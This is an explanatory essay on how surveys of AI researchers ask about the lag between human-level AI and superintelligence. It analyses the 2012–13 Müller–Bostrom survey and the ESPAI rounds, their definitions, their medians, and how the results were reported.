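# Asking how long after human-level AI superintelligence would come: the survey question and what its answers show

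## What the question asks, and how it differs from asking for a date

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance. Several large surveys of AI researchers cover it with a lag question. Respondents are told to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and they then give the percentage chance that far more capable AI will exist within two years of that point and the chance that it will exist within thirty. In a date question, which is more familiar, respondents name a calendar year or give the chance of an event by a certain year.

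The Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the lag question to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has since used its own version in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Both teams call human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, though they define it differently.

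Take an invented respondent, Anna, who works on machine learning. She is not sure that anyone will ever build HLMI and puts the chance at 80%. The lag question tells her to set that doubt aside. So she imagines a world in which HLMI exists, thinks about what would happen next, and writes 10% for two years and 50% for thirty. (Those are also the median answers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list for the 2016 survey.)

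### Conditional and joint probability

Anna's 50% is a conditional probability, the chance of one event assuming another has happened. She might imagine 100 equally likely futures, with HLMI appearing in 80 of them. In 40 of those 80, superintelligence follows within thirty years, and in 8 it follows within two. Her answer to the thirty-year question is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

The joint probability is the chance that both things happen, and for Anna that is 40 out of 100. Write H for "HLMI exists at some point" and S for "superintelligence exists within thirty years of HLMI". Then

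P(H and S) = P(H) × P(S given H) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Since P(H) cannot be larger than 1, the joint probability is never higher than the conditional one, and the two are equal for a respondent who is certain of HLMI. For a given conditional probability, the difference grows as P(H) falls. A colleague who agrees with Anna about what would follow HLMI, but gives HLMI only a 30% chance, has the same conditional probability of 50% and a joint probability of 15%.

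The lag question calls for the conditional figure. If Anna wrote 40%, she would be lowering her answer because HLMI might never exist, even though she was supposed to assume that it will exist. Nobody reading the form could tell, because 40% could also be the conditional answer of someone who expects slightly slower progress than Anna does, and neither team directly asked respondents for the chance that HLMI will ever exist.

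### Same lag, different date

Ben and Carla are two more invented researchers to compare with Anna. All three give HLMI an 80% chance and, to keep the arithmetic short, each puts that whole chance on a single year. The comparison also assumes that superintelligence cannot come before HLMI.

| | Year of HLMI, if it comes | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence reaches 40% |
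|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2035 | 10% | 50% | 2065 |
| Ben | 2085 | 10% | 50% | 2115 |
| Carla | 2060 | 25% | 95% | 2065 |

Anna and Ben agree completely about what happens after HLMI, but their dates for superintelligence are fifty years apart. Carla thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence follows HLMI within five years, while Anna gives the same chance to it following within thirty. Yet a date question would not distinguish Anna from Carla, because both would answer "40% by 2065".

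Doubt about whether HLMI will come also affects the date answer. A fourth researcher might give only a 50% chance of HLMI in 2035 and an 80% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years, which also comes to 40% by 2065. A single date answer therefore combines whether HLMI comes, when it comes and how fast AI improves afterwards, and the reader cannot separate them.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked a plain date question in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and asked when "we" would achieve it, and a quarter of the 80 people who replied chose "Never". Some of them may have thought HLMI impossible, and others may have expected AI to reach human level and then stall, but both groups would have given the same answer.

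When asking for the date of HLMI, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave the same instruction, but neither survey repeated it in the lag question. A respondent who fears that a war would halt research must therefore ignore that possibility when dating HLMI, but may let it lower the probability she gives in the lag question if she thinks the war could break out after HLMI exists. The difference is small for most respondents, though perhaps not for those who expect HLMI itself to be disruptive.

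### Where the lag starts and where it ends

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as machine intelligence able to do the work of "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the surveys from 2016 on, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents to these later surveys were also told to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, as in jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

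In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, call their definition more demanding than the 2012–13 one, and it clearly is. A system that did most jobs about as well as an average worker, at three times the wage, would plausibly meet the 2012–13 definition. It would fail the 2016 one on price alone, even if it could do every job.

The older wording is also ambiguous, and Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have done better to specify "most", which could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions in which most people work. One expert wrote back unable to say what a "typical human" is, and had to be persuaded to reply at all. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives another reason for changing the definition, which is that the team feared earlier respondents had taken HLMI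 to mean a fairly low level of performance. Because the two and thirty years are counted from the moment HLMI is reached, and the two series define HLMI differently, the same percentage in each refers to a different stretch of progress.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence in general terms as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". For the end of the lag, each team wrote its own threshold, based on how far machines surpass people across professions. The lag question shown to respondents included neither Bostrom's definition nor the word "superintelligence".

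### The speed of progress after human level

The length of the lag depends on how fast AI improves once it has reached human level, a phase that many writers call the takeoff. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

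Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had already separated this question from the question of dates. Most of the paper is about when computers will match the human brain, but a short section near the end argues that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI, whenever that is. Bostrom expected a feedback loop much like Good's, with AIs helping to build better AIs, but another of his arguments needs no such loop. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, a human-level AI moved to new hardware after eighteen months would think twice as fast, with no change to its software. Over the two spans in the survey question, the AI would become about 2.5 times faster after two years and about a million times faster after thirty. The second number is only an illustration, since Bostrom doubted that anyone could rely on the doubling for much more than fifteen years.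 He also noted that engineers might copy a skill from one AI into another, which nobody can do with human brains.

None of these arguments depends on when HLMI arrives. A researcher who thinks HLMI is a century away can still find Good's argument convincing, and one who expects it within the decade can think later progress will be slow, for example because the remaining problems are much harder. A lag question lets both say how fast they expect progress to be after HLMI without agreeing on when HLMI will arrive.

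Grace and colleagues describe the claim that AI would quickly become vastly superior to humans once HLMI exists, and then report the two-year answers from 2016 as the respondents' view of that claim. In the survey, the lag question is one of three about an intelligence explosion. The other two are about whether HLMI would make the world's technology improve perhaps ten times faster, and whether the argument from a feedback loop in AI research is broadly correct. Müller and Bostrom similarly took a low two-year figure in their own results to mean that experts thought a "fast takeoff" unlikely.

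### The designers' reasons

Müller and Bostrom say they wanted a high response rate, so they kept their questionnaire to four questions with simple choices, plus three about the respondent. They also wanted answers they could compare with earlier polls. To avoid words that would associate the questionnaire with a particular group or provoke resistance, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" and stayed away from "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence". They did not avoid such words entirely. The form's title included "artificial intelligence", which was on their list of terms to avoid, and the invitation letter named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*.

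Comparability with earlier polls justifies the wording of their date question much better than that of the lag question. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), one of the polls they wanted to match, asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, but not how long superintelligence would take after that. Its closest equivalent was a free-text question asking for a milestone that, if anyone ever reached it, would make the respondent expect HLMI within five years. Like the lag question, it combined a supposed event with a span of years, but it concerned the stage before HLMI. The answers ranged from rat-level intelligence to an AI that does AI research as well as a human.

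Comparability is a stronger reason for the later surveys to ask about a lag, because switching to a date partway through would have broken the series. AI Impacts based its direct HLMI date question on Müller and Bostrom's, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

But neither team published a reason for asking about a lag instead of a date, or for choosing two years and thirty years. Grace and colleagues mention only that they developed their questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. Any explanation is therefore a guess, but the format probably follows from the interest in takeoff speed, and it may also have been practical. Müller and Bostrom's date question had a box marked "never", and respondents who ticked it could still answer the lag question, because that question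 asked them to assume human-level AI would exist.

### How Bostrom used the answers

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the 2012–13 answers in two separate tables, one for the dates of HLMI and one for the lag between HLMI and superintelligence. He does not combine them into a calendar year for superintelligence.

He then disagrees with the respondents about both the date of HLMI and the lag before superintelligence. He thought the median answers gave too low a probability, 10%, that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100. He also gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence arriving relatively soon after HLMI. These adjustments shift the date of superintelligence in opposite directions, and he gives no numbers for either, so we can't tell whether he expected it earlier or later than the respondents did.

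Bostrom drew only a "weak conclusion" from the survey, because the samples were small and the opinions unreliable. He wrote that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that it might "perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence. He and Müller went further in their joint paper, where they wrote that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". That claim is about when superintelligence will arrive, but no respondent had given a date for it, and the paper does not show how they derived "a few decades" from the HLMI dates and the lag answers.

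## What the surveys asked and what researchers answered

The most recent round of ESPAI dates from 2024, and AI Impacts has published its results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The announcement on the group's home page has no figures for the lag question, so the medians from October 2023 are the latest to compare with earlier rounds.

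The figures from 2012 to 2023 record what researchers thought at the time, and many of the same people would probably answer differently today. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Nobody can check whether their lag answers were too low until HLMI exists.

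### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey: attendees of a 2011 meeting in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), attendees of two meetings on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012 (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100). They received 170 replies to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. According to the results page on PT-AI, the survey's website, 107 of the 170 respondents gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy.

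The lag question came third on the form. It assumes that "such HLMI will at some point exist", and its threshold for superintelligence is "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents picked each percentage from a drop-down menu that started at 0% and rose in steps of 1%.

The median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The table gives the medians for each group and the median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

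| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 (most-cited authors) | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| EETN (Greek AI association) | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| PT-AI (philosophy and theory) | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

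Only the AGI group had a thirty-year median above 60%. Its participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies, because they answered at a much higher rate than any other group. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford meetings, hosted the other and announced the poll there, so these respondents knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom also describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to building general intelligence. Without them, the pooled thirty-year median would be between 50% and 60%, since a pooled median always lies within the range of the separate groups' medians. The pooled median of 75% therefore depends a lot on who attended the Oxford meetings and who replied.

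The other groups don't clearly deserve more trust. Only one in ten of the Greek researchers answered, and the TOP100 figures come from 29 people. Still, the TOP100 row is the one to quote for the opinion of established AI researchers in 2013. Those respondents put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI at about 50%.

The mean answers were 19% for two years and 62% for thirty. The two-year mean is well above the median, which suggests that a minority gave high answers. The thirty-year mean is below the median of 75%, and there was no consensus around that median. The standard deviation was 35 percentage points, compared with about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so many respondents must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. Half gave 75% or more, so the lower half must have averaged less than 50% to bring the mean down to 62%.

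The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. In the abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the 50% date as "around 2040-2050", which covers the range of the four group medians. The groups disagreed much less about these dates than about the lag between HLMI and superintelligence. The most-cited authors put the 50% date only ten years later than the AGI participants did, but they gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years of HLMI, while the AGI participants gave it a 90% chance.

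### The ESPAI rounds

AI Impacts instead wrote individually to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences and whose addresses it could find. It heard from 352 people in 2016 (21% of those it contacted), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", whereas Müller and Bostrom's letter had named *Superintelligence*.

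In AI Impacts' 2022 wording, the ESPAI lag question opens with "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" and covers the same two periods. Its threshold is "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", defined in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

"All professions" is a harder threshold to meet than the "most professions" of 2012–13, but the bracket makes it easier. A machine with exactly the abilities of the first HLMI, running at a thousandth of the cost, would arguably be "vastly cheaper" and so count as superintelligence under this question, though few people would call it that in conversation. It is unknown how many respondents read the bracket this way.

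| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Technology speed-up within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

Respondents again disagreed widely, even though the figure stayed at 10%. For 2016, Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 1% to 25%, meaning that a quarter of respondents put the chance of superintelligence within two years at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

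The thirty-year medians of 50% and 60% are much lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75%, but close to what their three groups other than AGI answered. Because the two teams defined both HLMI and superintelligence differently, this similarity could be a coincidence rather than a sign that mainstream researchers have held the same view since 2013.

In 2023 only 282 people, about a tenth of all respondents, answered the lag question. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly gave each person a selection of the questions, and nobody got more than one of the three about an intelligence explosion. Another 298 people answered a question about a speed-up in technology, and 299 judged an argument. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes that people answered the questions they saw 96% of the time on average, so the small number is no sign that researchers avoided the topic.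 Because the questions were assigned randomly, the 282 should resemble the other respondents apart from chance differences, but they may differ from the 85% of invited researchers who never took part.

The HLMI dates come from many more people (1,714 in 2023) and a more complicated calculation. Half of the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within three fixed numbers of years. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The 2047 figure was calculated this way, so it is not the middle answer in a list of years, as Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is. Such results are still often described as medians, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field,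 describes the 2047 figure that way. (The first write-up of the 2022 round gives 2059 where the later paper has 2060.) The dates also depend on the question's wording, and respondents who were asked about full automation of labor instead of HLMI gave far later years.

By late 2026 some forecasters expected much earlier dates than 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That milestone is narrower than HLMI, and the forecast is one small group's view, but it suggests that a 2023 survey is already dated.

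### HLMI moved closer and the lag stayed the same

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The median answers about the lag between HLMI and superintelligence did not change.

Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when HLMI would come but not about what would happen next. These are separate beliefs, so changing only one is consistent. The pattern is also slight evidence against the suspicion that people answer every question about advanced AI from a general mood of excitement or doubt. If they did, their answers to the lag question should also have risen when their HLMI forecasts moved so much earlier.

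But the medians alone don't show whether the lag answers really stayed put, and 282 answers are weak evidence. With a random sample of that size, the middle answer could by chance come from anywhere between about the 44th and the 56th percentile of opinion among the people who would respond. Researchers also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 60% while opinion shifts somewhat, then jump to 50% or 70% after a small further shift. The move from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 may have been such a jump, and it came when the HLMI date had barely changed, from 2061 to 2060. Grace and colleagues report a significance test for the later thirteen-year move in the HLMI date, using the half of the sample that named years, and that change was far too large to put down to chance.

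The rounds also surveyed different people. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although respondents from the new venues held views similar to those from the old ones. The median can also stay steady while the individual answers on either side of it spread out or bunch together.

The comparison doesn't settle whether respondents lowered their lag answers because HLMI might never exist. If many did so in 2022 and a year of rapid progress then removed some of that doubt, their answers should have gone up even if they expected the same speed after HLMI. The answers didn't go up, but people can expect HLMI sooner without becoming surer that it will happen at all. Someone who was 80% confident of HLMI in 2022 may still have been 80% confident in 2023 and just expected it sooner, in which case the comparison wouldn't show whether doubt had lowered their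 answers.

### The tenfold speed-up

The speed-up question has the same form as the lag question, but it is about technology improving dramatically faster ("e.g. by a factor of ten") rather than about superintelligence. The medians were 20% and 80% in all three rounds. In 2016, the interquartile range for the two-year answer was 5% to 50%.

So researchers thought a speed-up in technology more likely than superintelligence over both periods. It should be more likely if superintelligence would itself speed up technology about tenfold, because every future with superintelligence would then also have a speed-up, and some futures would have a speed-up without superintelligence. HLMI by definition does research better and more cheaply than people, and a company could run many copies of it, so science might go ten times faster even if no machine were vastly better than a human scientist.

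The size of the gap at thirty years is harder to make sense of. Someone who gave both medians, 80% for the speed-up and 60% for superintelligence, must see at least a 20% chance of a speed-up without superintelligence. If the speed-up came ten years after HLMI and lasted, the next twenty years would bring as much progress as two centuries at the old pace. She would have to believe that after all this no machine was either vastly more capable than people or vastly cheaper, even though HLMI was already better and cheaper at every task when it arrived.

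She might have her reasons. The speed-up could come in year 28, too late to change much. Progress might speed up in medicine and energy while AI hits some limit. "All professions" is a strict condition that a single exception would fail. The factor of ten is only an example, so she may have had a smaller speed-up in mind. None of these reasons seems absurd, but together they have to account for a fifth of her probability. It seems at least as likely that respondents pictured a godlike intellect when they read "vastly better than humans" and paid little attention to "vastly cheaper".

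No respondent in 2023 saw both questions, so nobody can check this for individuals. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people in them. But the 20% above applies to a hypothetical person whose answers would match both medians, and there may be few such people.

The remaining question asked about the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median response in 2022 and 2023 was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. In AI Impacts' figures for 2023, 53% of respondents chose that option or a more favourable one, and 47% thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, so the median was only just in the middle category. An even chance of a speed-up within five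 years fits reasonably well between 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The claims differ slightly, though, since one can accept that a feedback loop *could* do this and still doubt that it would.

### How 75% became "less than 30 years"

Müller and Bostrom accurately report in their results section that experts gave "a significant probability" to superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. But in the abstract, which far more people read, they write that experts expect AI to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years" after HLMI.

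A reader who sees only "less than 30 years" in the abstract will probably take thirty years as an upper limit, but the median respondent left a 25% chance that superintelligence would take longer or never come. That chance can greatly raise the average lag. Suppose there is a 75% chance that superintelligence comes within thirty years of HLMI, with an average lag of fifteen years, and a 25% chance that it comes later, with an average lag of two hundred years. The overall average is then 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 200, or about 61 years, twice the thirty-year limit. The abstract's wording can still be defended, because people often use "expect" for anything more likely than not, and a 75% chance meets that standard.

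Saying that "experts" expected superintelligence in under thirty years also hides their disagreement. Half of the most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance or less of arriving within that time, so it would be strange to say that they expected it.

Grace and colleagues summarised their 2016 results in nearly the opposite way. Under a heading that calls explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable", they report the two-year median of 10% without giving the thirty-year median of 50% beside it. They also describe the question as being about AI that performs vastly better than humans "in all tasks", which leaves out the option of being vastly cheaper. The heading is fair for the two-year figure, since two years is a sensible period for judging an explosion. But a journalist comparing the 2012–13 abstract with the 2016 paper would think that experts had come to see superintelligence as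 less likely, even though the two-year median was 10% in both surveys.

In 2022, AI Impacts reported that the median respondent thought machines would "probably (60%)" be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. This wording is better than "experts expect" because it includes the probability, the period and the starting point.

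## How the meaning of "human level" changes the lag

In the 2012–13 survey, the lag starts when AI can do most professions as well as a typical worker and ends when it is far better at them than everyone. In ESPAI, the lag starts when AI is better and cheaper than people at every task and ends when it is "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" at all professions. Because both the start and the end differ, even someone who knew exactly how AI would develop might have to give the two surveys very different answers.

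### One future, two lags

ESPAI measures the lag from a higher threshold, partly because its definition also requires machines to be cheaper than people. In its notes on the term "human-level AI", AI Impacts distinguishes human-level performance at any cost from human-level performance at human cost. If the first capable machines are expensive, years could pass between the two.

The two lags also cover different kinds of progress. A large part of the 2012–13 lag is the time machines would take to improve from the level of a typical worker to that of the best worker in the world. That could take a long time, since people differ a great deal at any kind of mental work. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* rejects the idea of a single human level partly because of these differences. Under ESPAI's definition, machines have probably made most of this improvement before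 the lag begins, although the wording doesn't specify which human workers they have to outperform.

Falling cost alone could be enough to reach the end point of the ESPAI lag. If machines stopped improving on the day they reached HLMI and then only got cheaper, by 20% a year, they would cost about a ninth as much to run after ten years and about an eight-hundredth as much after thirty. A respondent who expected this and took "vastly cheaper" literally should have put the thirty-year chance close to 100%, far above the 2023 median of 60%. That respondent could still have doubts about physical jobs, because a robot roofer needs motors and metal, which may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

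The table follows one invented future through both sets of definitions.

| Year | What machines can do | 2012–13 survey | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Match a typical worker in most professions, often at a higher cost | HLMI | |
| 2046 | Far outperform the best person in most professions, but not yet match roofers and nurses at some of their tasks | Superintelligence | |
| 2058 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | | HLMI |
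| 2059 | Do the last few jobs vastly more cheaply too, thanks to a new generation of robots | | Superintelligence |

In this future, the lag is fourteen years by the 2012–13 survey's wording and one year by ESPAI's. In the first survey, a respondent who was certain of this future would put the chance of superintelligence at 0% within two years of human-level AI and 100% within thirty. In the second, the same respondent would answer 100% for both. Machines in 2050 would be superintelligent by one survey's wording but not yet at human level by the other's.

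Starting from a higher definition of "human level" doesn't guarantee a shorter lag, because ESPAI also requires machines to be far ahead in all professions. If robot roofers stayed only slightly better and cheaper than human ones until 2095, the ESPAI lag would be 37 years, while the 2012–13 lag would still be 14. So the surveys can't be compared by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

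### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

ESPAI also shows how much wording can matter even when two definitions are nearly the same. In each round, AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and others when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would. FAOL means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the answers gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

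Grace and colleagues call HLMI and FAOL "quite similar". An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, or be close to it. AI Impacts went further in its write-up of the 2016 round, saying that HLMI logically has to come after FAOL. Yet respondents put HLMI more than sixty years before FAOL in all three rounds, and 104 years before it in 2022. In 2016 they even expected HLMI before machines could replace AI researchers.

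*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw 2023 answers, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL appears there too, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting behind the published dates. Among people who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who gave the chance within twenty years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

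Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest some possibilities. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

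The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL didn't reach a 20% chance until 2051, when HLMI was already past 50%. Disruption alone could account for that only if it stopped or delayed the machines in at least three out of five futures in which they would otherwise have arrived by 2051. The average respondent is unlikely to have expected wars or bans on that scale.

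The job questions look like a better explanation. In 2016, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the job respondents had just named as one of the last to be automated, and 90 years for FAOL. For HLMI, it was 40 years. Respondents asked about FAOL had just thought about a very hard job and gave a date close to the one for that job, while those asked about HLMI went straight to "every task" without having to think of such a job.

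It isn't clear which group gave the distorted answer. Thinking about the hardest job may make people too pessimistic, or it may just remind them that "every" includes that job. If the second is true, many people who read the HLMI definition were picturing something easier than it describes, perhaps machines that can do nearly everything.

This matters for the lag because respondents counted it from HLMI. Someone who pictures HLMI as machines that do nearly everything would start counting before the hardest human work had been automated, so she should give lower chances of superintelligence soon afterwards. Higher chances should come from someone who pictures the last job being automated in the 2110s, since she may think that machines became superhuman at everything else decades earlier. The public data might show whether answers differed in this way, since random assignment should have put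 people from both groups among the 282 who answered the lag question in 2023. But only about ninety would have come from the FAOL group, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers. Together with other changes of method, this gives a median of 2073. One of his reasons for pooling is that readers rarely see the later FAOL date. Of seven papers he found that cited a date from the 2023 survey for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling is a reasonable compromise for a headline date, but it doesn't help with the lag answers, because nobody asked respondents for a lag counted from FAOL.

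A 2019 survey makes it harder to tell how closely respondents read definitions. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, set a lower bar for HLMI, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2019 respondents gave this milestone a 50% chance by 2060. The corresponding date for the stricter milestone, recalculated from the 2016 answers with the same method, was 2058, even though an easier milestone should get an earlier date.

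Despite that result, there is weak evidence that respondents noticed the lower bar. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the 2016 respondents about the stricter 2016 milestone again, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076. So among people asked in 2019, the easier milestone came sixteen years before the harder one, as it should. But the group asked about the harder milestone had only 49 people, and the shift from 2062 was not statistically significant.

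### What respondents disliked about the definition

Several people who took the 2012–13 survey complained about its definition of HLMI in the comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer was not sure what "most human professions" meant. He said people keep inventing professions, and the list will have changed completely by the time something like HLMI exists.

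The list of professions could change again during the lag. Suppose machines take over most of today's jobs and people move into new ones. If "most professions" at the end of the lag means the old list, machines may soon far surpass everyone, but if it means the new list, they may never do so, since people will have chosen those jobs because machines were still bad at them.

An anonymous respondent asked how to count professions. If "scientist" counts as one profession, machines will reach "most" sooner than if it counts as hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher". The same person asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify, and if so, thought machines might already have reached the target. Another respondent thought a combination of narrow systems, for work such as medical diagnosis and law, might meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

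Müller and Bostrom had something more capable in mind, since they thought HLMI in their sense could very likely pass a Turing test. The difference could change the lag a great deal. A general system that can learn any job can presumably learn AI research and help build its successor. A collection of separate programs for law and medicine may be no help with that, so a respondent who pictured such a collection had good reason to expect a longer lag.

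Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, objected that the questions seemed to assume people without augmentation. ESPAI specifies "unaided machines" but doesn't specify whether the people are unaided. If the best surgeon in the world may use last year's AI, machines that "greatly surpass" her must also surpass that AI, so the threshold for superintelligence rises each time the tools improve.

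ESPAI's "every task" wording avoids the argument over how many professions count as "most". But it also means that a single task machines can't do can delay the date from which the lag is measured by decades, however capable they are at everything else. Pei Wang, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), doubted that machines would match people profession by profession. He expected an AGI system's experience to differ so much from a person's that the two would solve different problems. If he is right, a machine could be highly intelligent and still never meet either survey's definition of HLMI.

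### When machines are ahead before they catch up

Machines don't improve at every skill at the same speed. The essay *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* concludes that when an AI first reaches human level on all the skills a task needs, it will already be well above human level on some of them. AI Impacts (2014) likewise expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice. If so, the lag might be close to zero.

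Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person four hours a week, for a total of forty hours. Machines do nine of the tasks a hundred times faster than a person but can't do the tenth, so they can't do the job. Then they learn to do the tenth in just under four hours. The other nine take them about 22 minutes altogether, so the whole job takes a little over four hours. When machines first become able to do the whole job, they therefore do it about nine times as fast as a person.

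The respondent has to decide whether that makes them "vastly better" at the job, but she can reasonably say that it does. ESPAI defines the start of the lag by tasks and the end by professions, so machines that have only just caught up on the last task may already be far ahead on every profession as a whole. If the end point were also defined by tasks, the machines would have to become vastly better at the tenth task too, however far ahead they were on the other nine, and the lag would depend entirely on how long that took.

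The slow task also limits how far ahead the machines can get. Even if they did the other nine tasks instantly, they would do the whole job only about ten times as fast as a person until they got faster at the tenth. Uneven progress therefore shortens the lag most when the last task is a small part of the work, and much less when it is most of the job. The median answer of 10% for two years suggests that most respondents were not imagining a near-zero lag, though some may have imagined uneven progress but not considered a ninefold lead vast.

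A commenter on the forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* suggests that a broadly human-level system may never exist, because AI may remain obviously worse than people in some respects and obviously better in others until it becomes superintelligent. If so, survey respondents who estimate the time from human-level AI to superintelligence are imagining a stage that AI will never go through.

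### Has the clock already started?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test.

Astra's capabilities are uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. These percentages aren't on a common scale, but the AutomationBench score alone is good evidence that Astra doesn't do every task better than people. ESPAI's definition of human level requires that, so by its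 definition the lag hasn't begun.

By other definitions, the lag may have started years ago. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with language models and co-wrote an essay saying so in 2023. Counted from that year, the two years in the lag question ended in 2025. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from far less reading, and he doesn't think current models qualify. Agüera y Arcas also said that many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, which makes the lag zero by their definition.

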